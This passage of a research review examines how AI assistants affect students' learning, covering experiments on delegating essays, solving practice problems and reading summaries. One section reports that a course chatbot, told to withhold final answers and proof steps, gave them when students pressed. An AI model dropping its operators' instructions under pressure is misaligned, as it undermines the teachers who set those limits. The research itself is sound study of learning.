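The results fit the prediction. Students who had AI do the writing handed in by far the best essays but had no advantage a week later, while those who asked for explanations kept most of their gain. The students who delegated the writing also spent 32% less time on reading and searching than those who asked for explanations, and 15% less time on the session overall.

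### How firm the result is

The evidence on types of use is the weakest part of the study, because only seven students fall into the group that had AI do the writing. Their week-two test result is compatible with anything from a loss of about one standard deviation to a gain of half of one. The sorting is also uncertain, since Claude Fable 5.1 put 18 students in that group when Contractor and Reyes had it label the same conversations. The boundary is hard to draw even in the paper's own example of a student who works with the AI. He asks for the main challenges of gene editing, then which is most important to address first, then what approaches look promising, which are almost word for word the parts of one of the essay questions.

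Students also chose how to use AI, and in Contractor and Reyes's model, those who delegate care less about learning or value their time more. They might therefore have remembered less whatever tool they used. Lack of knowledge at the start is a less likely explanation, because the seven who delegated had answered 43% of the first quiz correctly, against 27% for those who went on to ask for explanations. The 20 students who had AI both explain and write do not fit a simple contrast between the two uses, since they gained at least as much on the tests as those who only asked for explanations.

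Experiments that assign learners a way of using AI avoid the problem of learners choosing it themselves. Contractor and Reyes found six in which researchers steered some learners towards working with the AI, for example by giving them written guidance or a version that withheld answers. In four of the six, including the one by Hou and colleagues, these learners scored 0.13 to 0.78 standard deviations higher on later tests than learners who used the same tool without steering. Steering made no clear difference in the other two.

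The main comparison, between students with and without access to AI, is much stronger because it rests on random assignment. But the immediate test had only five questions, so the 7.2-point gain is about a third of a question per student. On the ten-question test a week later, the 3.9-point gain is about two-fifths of a question. The estimates hold up when Contractor and Reyes leave out each question in turn.

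Contractor and Reyes estimate that cheating explains roughly a fifth of the immediate effect. On the first test, about 17% of the students with AI broke the rules, by proctors' observations or their own admission, compared with about 4% of those without it. Excluding the students whom proctors caught lowers the effect from 0.28 to 0.24 SD, while excluding those who admitted cheating nearly halves it.

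The second test doesn't have this problem but is less precise. Its p-value is 0.068, so a difference at least this large would occur about 7% of the time if AI had no effect. The 95% confidence interval, the range of effects that fits the data reasonably well, runs from about zero to 0.44 SD. The sample is too small to tell whether the gain halved over the week or didn't shrink at all.

### Pooled estimates

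Contractor and Reyes also compared their results with 14 other randomised experiments that gave some students AI and others none, and tested both groups without it. The average effect was 0.19 SD (95% confidence interval 0.08 to 0.29), so their own effects of 0.28 and 0.21 SD are fairly typical.

The average combines very different results and kinds of AI use, from plain ChatGPT to programmes led by teachers. In an experiment by Bastani and colleagues, unrestricted GPT-4 lowered Turkish pupils' scores by 0.19 SD, while the structured prompts of Hou and colleagues raised scores by 0.86 SD. The three studies with effects above 0.5 SD all had fewer than 200 students. In the four with more than 500, effects ranged from −0.19 to 0.26 SD. Small studies with disappointing results are less likely to be published, and the average is not adjusted for that, so the true average may be lower.

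*A meta-analysis of the effect of generative AI on productivity and learning* (Maier, Gunzenhäuser and colleagues, 2026) includes ten studies of programming courses, with 1,069 learners, and separates those that allowed AI in the test from those that did not. The effect was 0.76 SD in the three studies that allowed it and −0.06 SD in the seven that did not, with an interval from −0.36 to 0.24. The 0.76 SD figure is close to the 0.7 SD of the widely cited meta-analysis that Yan and colleagues criticise.

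An average near zero in programming does not contradict Contractor and Reyes's 0.19, which lies within that interval. Only four of the ten programming studies were experiments, and the other six compared groups that were not formed at random. Delegation may also be especially tempting in programming, because an assistant can return working code for a whole exercise, but the results don't show that this explains the low average.

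Mahmoud describes a 2026 meta-analysis by Boolzen and colleagues that first found a positive average effect in science, technology, engineering and mathematics. After they corrected for publication bias, their analysis favoured no overall effect. The studies differed so much that a new one could plausibly find harm, no effect or a benefit.

The mathematics meta-analysis is more positive, averaging 0.52 SD, but most of its studies used AI as part of teaching. Strohmaier and colleagues found an effect of 0.68 SD where AI supplemented a teacher and 0.09 SD where it replaced one. The effect was 0.21 SD (interval −0.11 to 0.55) where neither group had a teacher, the condition closest to a student working alone with a chatbot. Only three of the 37 studies tested students after a delay. The analysis does not separate aided from unaided tests, so some of these gains may also reflect help during the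 test.

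## What is lost when the assistant solves the practice problems

Students do textbook exercises because solving them builds their skills, so a student who gets the solutions from an assistant may hand in correct answers and learn little. Psychologists use the term offloading for handing mental work to an external aid. Much of it is harmless, but it harms learning when it replaces the work students learn from. A physics student with a calculator still decides what to multiply and whether the result makes sense. Rismanchian and colleagues contrast this with pasting a whole word problem into a chatbot and copying the reply, which hands over those decisions too.

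### How a practice problem teaches

Bastani and colleagues (2024), in *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*, had Turkish high-school students practise on problems such as finding the equation of the line that passes through (−2, 3) and is parallel to 2x − 3y + 5 = 0.

She first has to choose a method. The word "slope" isn't in the problem, so she must remember that parallel lines have the same slope and see that this helps here. She then mistakes the 2 in front of the x for the slope and gets y = 2x + 7. When she sketches both lines to check, they cross at (−4, −1), so they aren't parallel. To find the error, she puts the point (−2, 3) into her equation. It fits, so the slope must be wrong. She rearranges the original equation into y = (2/3)x + 5/3, reads off a slope of 2/3, and gets 2x − 3y + 13 = 0. She now knows that the number in front of the x is the slope only when y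 stands alone on the other side.

If she had asked an assistant for the solution, she would probably have read that the slope is 2/3 and agreed. The solution would have started with slopes, so she would not have had to think of them herself. She would not have written down 2, so she would not have found out that she misreads equations of this form, or had an error to find and fix. If the exam gave her 4x + 5y = 1, she might well say that the slope is 4, when it is −4/5.

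A student reading a solution can agree with a step she would never have thought of, because she only has to see that it follows from the one before. When she solves the problem herself, she has to choose each step from many equally valid ones, most of which don't lead to a solution.

Memory research supports this. *Inquiry-Based Mathematics Education* (2022), a critique of teaching by discovery, gives the example that people remember a word better if they complete "FAST: R_P_D" themselves than if they read "FAST: RAPID". But students do not always learn best by struggling alone. A student who has forgotten what a slope is will learn little by staring at the problem for an hour. The critique cites a meta-analysis of 360 comparisons in which learners who had to invent things for themselves did 0.15 SD worse than those taught in other ways. Learners who explored with guidance did 0.50 SD better,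 and those whose teachers prompted them to explain did 0.36 SD better.

### Asking for help and asking for the answer

Chen and colleagues' study of the proof-writing course at Carnegie Mellon distinguished answer-seeking from help-seeking. In answer-seeking, students ask for a full solution or something they could hand in. In help-seeking, they ask for support with their own reasoning, such as a hint or a check on one step. The two differ in what the student still has to do after the reply, as these invented requests about the parallel line show.

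| Request | Who chooses the method | Who locates the error | Who repairs it |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Find the line." | Assistant | Nobody, as the student makes none | Nobody |
| "Which fact about parallel lines do I need?" | Assistant | Student | Student |
| "Here is my work. Is the answer right?" | Student | Student, once she knows there is one | Student |
| "Here is my work. Please correct it." | Student | Assistant | Assistant |

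A student may intend to learn from a solution and still ask the chatbot to do the work. One student in the proof course asked the chatbot to solve a problem and promised to try to make sense of the solution. When the chatbot gave a formula and suggested checking it by substitution, the student replied, "Could you do the next step".

The chatbot had instructions to withhold final answers and complete proof steps, but it stopped withholding them when pressed. In one exchange it began with guiding questions, gave a substitution when the student said "I don't know, tell me", and gave the factorisation when the student asked for the answer. Of the 106 students who used it between the second and third midterms, 51 started at least one session by seeking an answer.

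Timing matters too. One student told the researchers they had asked for the solution to a bonus problem from the previous week after failing to understand it. Asking then could not replace an attempt at current homework, and the solution may have been just what the student needed.

Asking for help can also fail when the help is wrong. Another student tried to count the five-card hands with exactly two jacks by choosing the jacks, then three different ranks for the other cards, then their suits. This gives 84,480 hands instead of the correct 103,776, because it misses hands such as two jacks, two kings and a five. The chatbot wrongly told the student that the method counted some hands twice, so the student, who had done what a teacher would ask, was now looking for the wrong error.

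### Experiments that randomise access

Bastani and colleagues ran the best-known experiment in autumn 2023 and published it in a journal in 2025. Nearly 1,000 students in about fifty classes at one Turkish high school attended four 90-minute mathematics sessions. In each session, a teacher reviewed a topic, then students practised and took a closed-book exam with problems very similar to the practice ones. The researchers randomly assigned whole classes to practise with their books and notes, with a chat interface based on GPT-4, or with a version of GPT-4 that gave hints.

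Students with the plain GPT-4 interface averaged 42 out of 100 on the practice problems, 48% higher than the 28 averaged by students with books. On the exam they averaged 27, which was 17% lower than the book group's 32. Students with the hint-giving version averaged about 65 in practice, 127% higher than the book group, but scored almost exactly the same as that group on the exam. Students with the plain version did not think they had learned less, and those with hints thought they had done better on the exam than they would have otherwise.

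GPT-4's mistakes do not seem to explain the loss, although it made many. When Bastani and colleagues asked it "What is the answer?" ten times for each of the 57 practice problems, it was right only 51% of the time. But students did not do detectably worse on exam problems whose practice counterparts GPT-4 tended to get wrong through faulty reasoning. Most students were probably copying during practice, because arithmetic slips hurt their practice marks about as much as faulty reasoning did, and students who were reading the solutions should have caught more of the slips.

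A more accurate model does not remove the problem. In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-5 the solution to every problem in advance, so that people could get a correct answer by typing one word. They recruited 1,222 American adults online for three experiments of about 15 minutes each. Some people had GPT-5 in a sidebar for the first problems and then lost it without warning, while the others worked unaided throughout. Everyone could skip problems, and pay did not depend on correct answers.

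| Experiment | Unaided problems solved, after AI | Unaided problems solved, never had AI | Skipped, after AI | Skipped, never had AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Fractions | 57% | 74% | 20% | 11% |
| 2. Fractions, improved design | 71% | 77% | 10% | 7% |
| 3. Reading comprehension | 76% | 89% | 8% | 1% |

The first experiment overstates the loss. Liu and colleagues excluded people who solved fewer than three of the practice problems, but someone with GPT-5 could solve three without knowing fractions. This removed 26% of the people without AI and only 3% of those with it, which left a stronger group without AI. In the second experiment, they screened people with a test before giving anyone AI. The gap in solved problems shrank from 17 points to 6, and the gap in skipping was no longer statistically significant.

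Giving up explains at most about half of the loss in Liu and colleagues' three experiments, although they emphasise persistence. In each experiment, the gap in skipping is only about half the gap in solving, so even if people would have solved every extra problem they skipped, the rest of the loss comes from people who tried and got the answer wrong. Nobody tested them hours or days later, so the experiments do not show whether the reluctance to keep trying lasts. People working for a flat fee may also give up more easily than students who need to pass a course.

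University students have shown a similar loss. *Is ChatGPT a Boon or a Bane for Learning?* (Li, Liu and Ye, January 2026) reports on 583 students in 12 analytics courses, and *The Answer Machine*, a blog review, gives its main results. Students who practised with standard ChatGPT, running GPT-4, scored 7.14 points higher in practice than students with a search engine, but 4.18 points lower on a paper exam without tools. On multiple-choice and similar questions, the loss was 7.7 points. Students who used a version with about 200 words of instructions to guide them and withhold the final answer scored 9.23 points above the search-engine group on the exam, and the gains were still present weeks later. This version did better than the hint-giving one in Turkey, although students who already knew more of the course gained more from it.

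Working adults can also learn less when they use an assistant. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) asked 52 software developers to complete two short tasks with Trio, a Python library for programs that do several things at once, which none of them had used before. They had up to 35 minutes, written instructions and web search, and a randomly chosen half also had a GPT-4o assistant that could write all the code. On a quiz taken without AI immediately afterwards, the developers with the assistant scored 4.15 points lower out of 27, or 0.74 SD. Shen and Tamkin call this a 17% difference, though 4.15 points is about 15% of the total. The assistant did not make people significantly faster, although four of the 26 developers without it ran out of time.

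The developers without AI also made more mistakes. Half of them hit three or more errors while coding, while developers in the AI group typically hit one. Some of these errors involved Trio's central ideas. In asynchronous code, for example, a programmer has to tell the program to wait for certain functions, and forgetting to do so produces a warning that is hard to resolve without understanding the rule. The groups differed most on the quiz questions about finding bugs, which fits the idea that people learn to fix errors by making them. But Shen and Tamkin did not plan that comparison in advance, and it rests on part of a 14-question quiz.

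In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), people solved logic puzzles alone, then with either no AI or AI at a randomly chosen price, then alone again. Between the two solo rounds, the scoring rate rose by 1.95 for people with no AI, 1.66 for those with expensive AI and 1.32 for those with cheap AI. This order would be expected if each request for help replaced some practice, but even the largest difference, between cheap AI and none, could be due to chance.

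### Evidence from how people chose to ask

In these experiments, as in Contractor and Reyes's, people chose how to use the AI and were not assigned to ask for answers, so comparisons between ways of asking are weaker evidence than the results above. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) sorts the evidence mainly by this distinction.

Shen and Tamkin watched screen recordings of the developers who had the assistant and sorted 24 of them by how they used it.

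| Use of the assistant | Developers | Average minutes | Quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write code, then asked questions to understand the code | 2 | 24 | 86% |
| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 24 | 68% |
| Asked only about concepts and fixed their own errors | 7 | 22 | 65% |
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 19.5 | 39% |
| Began with a question or two, then had it write the code | 4 | 22 | 35% |
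| Had it check and fix their code again and again | 4 | 31 | 24% |

The developers who had the assistant fix their code spent the most time and learned the least. They wrote some code themselves but left the assistant to find and fix the errors, which may be why they learned so little. They may also have been the weakest programmers and had more to fix. The best scores came from two people who got the full solution first and then questioned it, so seeing the answer early does not necessarily prevent learning. But two people are far too few to recommend this as a method.

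In Liu and colleagues' second experiment, people reported afterwards how they had used GPT-5. The 61% who had mainly asked for answers solved 65% of the problems given without AI, and the 27% who had asked for hints or clarification solved 76%. The comparison group, who never had AI, solved 77%. These groups had not differed significantly on the test they took before the AI was available.

The remaining 12% said they had not used the AI at all, and they solved 89% of the problems. They had practised unaided, like the comparison group, yet did 12 points better. The most likely reason is that people who ignore an assistant are already more able or more determined, and the short first test did not detect this. In that case, the answer-seekers' poor result must partly reflect lower ability or determination. If having GPT-5 harmed only the answer-seekers, the 6-point loss for the whole group implies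 that they lost about 10 points (6 ÷ 0.61). That is a little less than the 12 points by which they trailed the comparison group, but still a large effect for a quarter of an hour.

In the proof course, Chen and colleagues found that every 100 extra messages a student sent to the chatbot were associated with a score 3.02 points lower on the next exam, after adjusting for earlier grades and confidence. Less confident students sent more messages, so some of the link may come from struggling students seeking more help. But these students also made more use of a second tool, which commented on a proof only after the student had submitted an attempt, and using that tool was not associated with lower scores. If struggling were the whole explanation, use of both tools should be associated with lower scores.

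In the ALEKS records, which cover years of ordinary study, Rismanchian and colleagues found that after ChatGPT's release, the time students took on word problems in unsupervised placement tests fell by 11.6% relative to graph problems. In supervised tests it did not change. If students had become quicker for a harmless reason, such as better teaching, they should have become quicker in supervised tests too. However, the study's figures on study time and retention come from different sets of students, so the records cannot show that the students who rushed their practice were the ones who later failed.

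### Less time, less effort or less feedback

Spending less time on homework may explain some of the loss at home, because the Chinese pupils who used AI but kept up their homework time did about as well in exams as non-users. But time cannot fully explain how AI affects learning. Bastani and colleagues found a loss within fixed class sessions, and the developers with the assistant spent about as long on their tasks as those without it. In Contractor and Reyes's experiment, both groups spent the same amount of time and the AI group gained.

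How students use their practice time seems to matter more than how long they practice. According to *The Answer Machine*, each extra minute of practice was associated with 4.3 more exam points for students whose chatbot withheld answers, and with no reliable gain for students using standard ChatGPT. Students chose how long to practice, so this is a correlation, but it fits the example of the parallel line. Reading a solution for ten minutes involves no more decisions about the method than reading it for one.

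Effort helps only if it goes into the right work. Nine of the developers in Shen and Tamkin's study pasted in the assistant's code, and nine typed it out by hand. Typing took longer but did not noticeably improve quiz scores. Copying out a solution to the parallel-line problem would probably help the student just as little, because someone else had already made the decisions.

The role of feedback is harder to judge. The Turkish students with the hint-giving version could ask whether an answer was right whenever they liked, yet they did no better in the exam than classmates with only books and notes. A lack of feedback therefore does not seem to explain the loss among students with the plain version. Students may instead lack feedback on their own thinking. In Liu and colleagues' experiments, everyone saw the correct solution after a wrong answer, but people who submitted GPT-5's answers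 seldom gave a wrong one, so any misunderstanding of fractions stayed hidden until they had to work without the assistant.

The evidence therefore suggests that students learn less mainly because they put less effort into choosing, checking and repairing, though no experiment has isolated this cause. The hint-giving version in Turkey differed from the plain one in having the correct solutions and the teachers' notes on common mistakes, and in asking students to show their work. Any of these differences could have prevented the loss in learning.

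### What the null results imply

Several experiments, including the proof course, found that people did better work with AI but showed no clear change in learning. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* summarises an experiment by Fan and colleagues (2025), who gave ChatGPT to some of 117 participants. The AI group wrote better essays but did not differ detectably from the others in knowledge gained or in transfer. Chen and colleagues describe a programming experiment by Bassner and colleagues (2026). Students with either ChatGPT or a tutor that gave hints did better on a 90-minute exercise than students without AI, but did not learn significantly more.

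In the proof course, early access to AI had no statistically significant effect on the next exam, but it may still have made a difference. The estimated effect was −2.5 points, with a 95% confidence interval from −5.6 to +0.7. That rules out a large gain but is consistent with a loss twice the size of the homework improvement. An average near zero can also combine gains and losses, if some students used the assistant to understand the material and others to avoid it.

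Less practice may not always mean less learning. Contractor and Reyes describe a 2026 experiment in which 572 students at the University of Nottingham had a 15-minute lesson in Esperanto and about 20 minutes of practice questions, with or without ChatGPT. Those with ChatGPT attempted fewer questions, but on an unaided test, students with unrestricted access to it scored about the same as those who could only browse the web (+0.04 SD). Something they got from ChatGPT, perhaps its explanations, may have made up for the missing practice. Students given written guidance on using it to learn did no better (−0.12 SD, also not a clear difference).

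Solutions can also teach people who would otherwise get no help. *ChatGPT-generated help produces learning gains equivalent to human tutor-authored help* reports a 2024 experiment with 274 people in which worked solutions by ChatGPT produced learning gains of 17% in mathematics, compared with about 2% for people who got no help. In the Turkish experiment, by contrast, the comparison group had a teacher's review and a textbook. A student who is completely stuck and has no other help loses little practice by reading a solution.

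One of the larger gains was in a skill that a chatbot cannot perform. Contractor and Reyes describe a 2025 experiment in which 187 dental students at Wuhan University spent a week learning operative techniques from videos. Some also used ChatGPT-3.5, and they scored 0.67 SD higher than the others on an unaided test in virtual reality. They could ask ChatGPT about a procedure as often as they liked but still had to carry it out themselves.

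## Reading the assistant's summary in place of the source

Students can have an assistant do their reading as well as their exercises, and it can reduce a 30-page chapter to ten bullet points in seconds. The lost learning is harder to notice than when students copy solutions, because they usually don't hand in anything for their reading.

### What a reader does with a hard text

Suppose a pupil has four pages to read on the Cuban Missile Crisis. The first page mentions that the United States had nuclear missiles in Turkey, close to the Soviet Union. The next two describe how American spy planes found Soviet missile sites in Cuba in October 1962, and how President Kennedy sent the navy to stop more missiles from arriving. On the last page the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, agrees to remove the missiles from Cuba. In return Kennedy promises publicly not to invade Cuba, and privately to take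 the American missiles out of Turkey.

To understand this account, the pupil has to pick out the important details, since the missiles in Turkey matter more than the type of spy plane. He has to connect the first page with the last to see why Khrushchev cared about Turkey. If he skimmed the first page, the deal will puzzle him, and he can go back to that page. If his teacher asks who won, he has to reorganise the events, which are given by date, around what each side wanted and got.

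According to *Effects of LLM use and note-taking on reading comprehension and memory* (Kreijkes, Kewenig and colleagues, 2026), a reader has to follow the words and sentences, grasp the ideas they state, and build a mental model of the situation the text describes. Building that model depends on inferences that link parts of the text to each other and to what the reader already knows.

Now suppose the pupil asks for a summary and learns that Khrushchev removed the missiles after a naval blockade and an American promise not to invade Cuba. That is true, but he would probably conclude that Kennedy gave up very little. He could ask whether there was more to the deal, but nothing in the summary would give him a reason to.

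An assistant can also simplify a text by replacing its hard words and long sentences while keeping its ideas in the same order. This leaves the reader with more of the work of understanding it than a summary does.

| Reader's work | Who does it with a summary | Who does it with a simplified version |
|---|---|---|
| Follow words and sentences | Mostly the assistant | Mostly the assistant |
| Select what matters | Assistant | Reader |
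| Connect separate parts | Assistant, if it keeps both parts | Reader |
| Notice gaps | Often nobody, as omissions don't show | Reader |
| Reorganise | Assistant | Reader |

The table applies when the simplified version keeps everything, which is hard to achieve. Guidroz, Ardila and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-based Lossless Text Simplification and its Effect on User Comprehension*, had a model refine its drafts to lose as little information as possible. An ordinary request to "make this simpler" may well produce something closer to a summary.

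### When a shorter or simpler text helps

A summary is most useful when the reader can barely follow the original. A first-year biology student who opens a journal article may not know half the terms in its first paragraph. A plain account of what the researchers asked and found gives her something to connect the details to when she tries the article again. A summary is also a sensible way to decide which of ten articles to read.

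A summary may be more useful when readers can ask questions about it. In *ReLay* (2026), 50 people understood more from plain-language summaries that they could discuss with a language model than from fixed summaries written by people. But those who sent more messages did not gain noticeably more. The AI summaries were also shorter, which may explain part of the difference.

The benefit is less certain when readers can understand the original. Murphy Odo (2025), in *Comprehensibility of AI-generated and human simplified texts for L2 learners*, compared an original passage with versions simplified by experts and by AI. Second-language readers found neither simplified version easier to understand than the original after he accounted for their familiarity with the topic.

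*Differential effects of GPT-based tools on comprehension of standardized passages* (Etkin, Etkin and colleagues, 2025) tested what happens when a summary replaces the text. In March 2024, 195 Americans aged 18 to 22 read five passages from the ACT, a college admissions test. They read one passage without AI and each of the others with a different tool based on GPT-4. One tool showed a summary instead of the passage, and another divided the text into a collapsible outline. The other two were chatbots beside the full passage, one that answered participants' questions and one that discussed the passage by asking them questions. Participants moved on when they felt ready, then answered ten questions without the passage.

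Etkin and colleagues concluded that AI tools help weak readers and harm strong ones. Participants who scored below the median without AI rose from 45% to 55% with the summary, while the rest fell from 82.5% to 66.5%. But much of this pattern would appear even if the tools did nothing. Some people scored below the median because of bad luck, such as getting a passage on a subject they know nothing about, and they will tend to do better on the next passage whatever help they have. Similarly, some of the strong group had good luck and will tend to do worse.

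Grouping participants by their earlier SAT or ACT scores avoids this problem, because luck on one passage in the experiment cannot affect the grouping.

| Participants | Number | Full passage, no AI | Summary only | Full passage with questioning chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Higher SAT or ACT scores | 71 | 76.5% | 67.6% | 72.1% |
| Lower SAT or ACT scores | 71 | 66.2% | 61.5% | 71.7% |
| Took neither test | 53 | 62.1% | 56.8% | 70.2% |

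All three groups scored lower with the summary, though only the strong readers' drop, about 9 points, was statistically significant. The average across the whole sample fell from about 69% to 62%. Strong readers probably lost the most because they would have taken in more of the details that the summary left out. But the two weaker groups gained 5.5 and 8 points when the chatbot questioned them with the full passage in view.

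People took the test immediately, so these results don't show what they remembered later. The passages were also the kind American teenagers read for college admission, so the results are weak evidence of how a beginner would do with a journal article.

Simplified texts also have a drawback for pupils who are still learning to read well. According to *AI and Reading Comprehension*, from Shanahan on Literacy, research has overwhelmingly rejected the old advice that pupils learn to read best from texts at their own level, and pupils gain more from having to make sense of harder ones. A pupil who always asks for an easier version may learn the content but miss the reading practice.

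### Using a chatbot, taking notes, or both

Kreijkes and colleagues compared a chatbot with note-taking as ways of studying a text. Between March and July 2024, pupils aged 14 and 15 at seven English secondary schools studied two passages of about 385 words, one on apartheid and one on the Cuban Missile Crisis. The analysis covers 344 of the 405 pupils who took part. Every pupil studied one passage with a chatbot based on GPT-3.5. For the other passage, 184 pupils took notes without the chatbot, and 160 used the chatbot and took notes.

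Pupils spent 10 to 15 minutes on each passage and had it in front of them throughout. The instructions suggested ways to use the time, such as finding the key ideas and making connections. Nobody mentioned a test, but three days later the pupils answered questions on both passages without help. Some questions asked for facts stated in the text. Others tested comprehension by requiring pupils to combine parts of the text or infer something it only implied. Pupils also wrote down everything they could remember.

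| Way of studying | Facts (out of 20) | Comprehension (out of 12) | Free recall (out of 50) |
|---|---|---|---|
| *184 pupils:* chatbot | 8.8 | 4.0 | 4.3 |
| *The same pupils:* notes | 10.8 | 4.9 | 5.4 |
| *160 pupils:* chatbot | 9.0 | 3.8 | 4.3 |
| *The same pupils:* chatbot and notes | 9.7 | 4.1 | 4.2 |

Pupils who took notes scored higher than those who used the chatbot on all three measures, by about 0.4 SD on facts and comprehension. Pupils who did both scored only about 0.14 SD higher than those who used the chatbot alone on the same two measures, and did no better on free recall. Extra time does not explain the difference, because pupils who took notes spent only a minute or so longer on the passage, and pupils who spent longer did not score reliably higher.

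The experiment had no group that only read the passage, so it cannot show that the chatbot did any harm. The chatbot may have helped a little, and notes may have helped more. Pupils asked for more information or a deeper explanation in 2,265 of their 4,929 prompts, and asked the chatbot to condense something in only 749. Many of their questions went beyond the passage, such as why it took so long to free Nelson Mandela, so they may have learned things from the answers that the test did not cover.

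Still, the result fits the idea that readers learn much of the material by selecting and rewording it themselves. Pupils writing notes have to decide what to put down, but they can read a chatbot's replies without making such choices. A newer model would give better explanations than GPT-3.5, but pupils could read those just as passively.

However, among pupils who had tried the chatbot and notes separately, 42% preferred the chatbot and 27% preferred notes. On average, they also rated the chatbot more helpful for understanding and learning the text. Among those who had tried the chatbot with and without notes, half preferred the combination and 16% preferred the chatbot alone. The most common reason for preferring the chatbot alone was that it did the work for them.

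### An assistant's answer against web pages

Outside school, the alternative to an assistant is often a web search. Melumad and Yun (2025), in *Experimental Evidence of the Effects of Large Language Models Versus Web Search*, argue that people learn less deeply from an AI's synthesis than from a web search, even when both contain the same facts, because they don't have to find and combine sources themselves. They ran seven experiments with 10,462 participants. In a typical one, people researched how to plant a vegetable garden with ChatGPT or Google, then wrote advice for a friend.

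Participants who used ChatGPT spent less time learning and wrote shorter, more generic advice with fewer facts. They also felt they had learned less, unlike the English pupils, who rated the chatbot highly. Other participants, who did not know which tool each writer had used, found the ChatGPT group's advice less helpful and were less likely to follow it.

Two further experiments, described by Hedrih (2026) in *Learning from AI summaries leads to shallower knowledge than web search*, make it less likely that the difference arose because Google showed people more varied information. In one, 1,979 people each typed a single query and received the same facts, either as a set of linked web pages or as a ChatGPT-style summary. In the other, everyone used Google to research a healthier lifestyle, but some read Google's AI Overview summary and others read the standard results. In both experiments,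 advice based on the web pages was richer.

Melumad and Yun also tested a version of ChatGPT that gave live web links alongside its answers, and its users still developed shallower knowledge than people using ordinary Google. In *Learning via ChatGPT leads to shallower knowledge than using Google search* (Melumad, 2025), Melumad writes that people who had a summary were not motivated to look further. Only about one in four of the roughly 800 participants clicked on any link, according to Science News Explores' *Chatbots may make learning feel easy*. A student who intends to check the sources after reading the summary may well not open them either.

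These experiments measured knowledge through the advice people wrote and their own reports, so someone who had learned a lot but didn't bother to write it down would seem to have learned little. This is more likely because participants' pay did not depend on the quality of their advice. The main experiments also did not hold study time equal. An earlier experiment with students, *Cognitive ease at a cost* (Stadler, Bannert and Sailer, 2024), had results consistent with these experiments. Students who researched a scientific question with an AI model made less mental effort and went into less depth than those who used a search engine.

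### A surprise test after 45 days

*ChatGPT as a cognitive crutch* (Barcaui, 2025) tested students after a much longer delay. In November 2024, 120 business students at a Brazilian university had two weeks to research a topic in artificial intelligence and prepare a ten-minute presentation for a small group of classmates. Half, chosen at random, could use ChatGPT with GPT-4. The others could use course notes, textbooks, library databases and ordinary web search, but no AI.

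About 45 days later, 85 of the students took a surprise test of 20 multiple-choice questions. Those who had used ChatGPT averaged 57.5%, and the others 68.5%, a difference of 0.68 SD.

The ChatGPT group also reported spending less time on the task, 3.2 hours against 5.8 for the others. Barcaui therefore estimated that if both groups had spent about 4.5 hours, the ChatGPT group would have scored 58.5% and the others 65%. On that estimate, study time accounts for about two-fifths of the 11-point gap, and some other effect of ChatGPT accounts for the rest.

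That split is not reliable. Few students in either group studied for about 4.5 hours, so the estimate relies heavily on extrapolation. The students also reported their own hours, and errors in those reports tend to make time look less important than it is. The arithmetic is also inconsistent. Both groups' averages were about 1.3 hours from 4.5, and the method gives an hour of study the same value in each group, so the adjustment should have moved both scores by the same amount. Instead, it lowered one by 3.5 points and raised the other by only 1.

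The total gap is better evidence because it rests on random assignment, although 29% of the students did not return for the test. Its meaning is less clear, because each student presented one topic but the test covered the whole set, so it measured more than what students remembered from their own preparation. Nobody tested the students right after the presentations, and Barcaui's forgetting curves, which show a steeper drop for the ChatGPT group, assume that both groups started at 100%. The ChatGPT group may have forgotten faster or known less from the start.

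### Why one experiment found a gain and another a loss

Contractor and Reyes found that students who used AI remembered slightly more after a week than students who didn't, while Barcaui found that AI users remembered much less after six weeks. The longer delay alone could explain the difference only if AI users forgot faster, and neither experiment can show whether they did. Differences in the conditions under which students studied are more likely to matter.

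The most obvious difference between the studies is study time. Contractor and Reyes's two groups studied for about the same time, while Barcaui's students could stop whenever their presentation was ready.

His figures show how AI users could learn faster and still end up knowing less. The test offered five answers to each question, so guessing would score about 20%. The ChatGPT group scored 37.5 points above that after 3.2 hours of study, or about 12 points an hour. The other group scored 48.5 points above it after 5.8 hours, or about 8 points an hour. This comparison favors ChatGPT, because the first hours of study usually teach the most and some students already knew part of the material. But it shows that learning faster would not have made up for studying less.

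The tasks differed too. Contractor and Reyes told students that their main task was to learn the topic and that they would be assessed, and few of those with AI used it to summarise the reading. Barcaui's students had to produce an ungraded presentation, and could use ChatGPT to structure it and combine information from different sources, so it could do the selecting and reorganising that a reader would otherwise do.

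Ordinary homework is probably closer to Barcaui's task, because students choose when to stop and often have to hand in or present something that an assistant can largely produce.

### Reading with the assistant beside the source

The closest evidence on combining a chatbot with note-taking comes from the English pupils who did both. They did better than when they used the chatbot alone, but other pupils gained more from taking notes without the chatbot. That second comparison is less certain because it is between different groups of pupils.

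One possible reason is that some of these pupils pasted much of their notes from the chatbot. For about a quarter of the pupils, more than 70% of the three-word sequences in their notes also appeared in the chatbot's replies, and for one in six the figure was over 90%. The pupils also had to take notes and use the chatbot in the same quarter of an hour, and sent 6 prompts on average, compared with 9 when they had only the chatbot.

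Kreijkes and colleagues recommend that pupils first read the text, using the assistant to clear up whatever they don't follow, and then take notes without it. Nobody has tested this order, but it would at least stop the copying. The pupil reading about the missile crisis could ask what a blockade is, or why the missiles in Turkey worried Khrushchev. After the last page he would close the chat and write, in his own words, what each side wanted and got.

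A summary is also more useful if he reads it after writing these notes. If the summary leaves out Turkey and his notes include it, he has to decide whether it matters. If it mentions something he missed, he knows which page to read again. If he reads the summary first, he may look only for the points it mentions.

Thomas (2026), in *How To Use AI for the Ancient Art of Close Reading*, describes a similar routine for a whole book. A colleague first generated a summary of each chapter as background for the assistant, and told it not to give away what came later. He then read the full text, stopping to ask questions. He asked for counterexamples when he doubted the author's argument, and asked several questions about a failed chief executive whose story interested him. Optional steps included having the assistant quiz him at the end of a chapter and making flashcards as he read.

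This enthusiastic account comes from people who teach a course on the method, and no one measured what the reader remembered. The reader was also plainly keen to read the book. A student who doesn't want to read the chapter could use the same summaries to avoid it. The full routine takes some setting up, but a student can get much of its benefit by uploading one chapter, reading it from the beginning, and telling the assistant which page they have reached.

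## Why a clear explanation can feel like understanding

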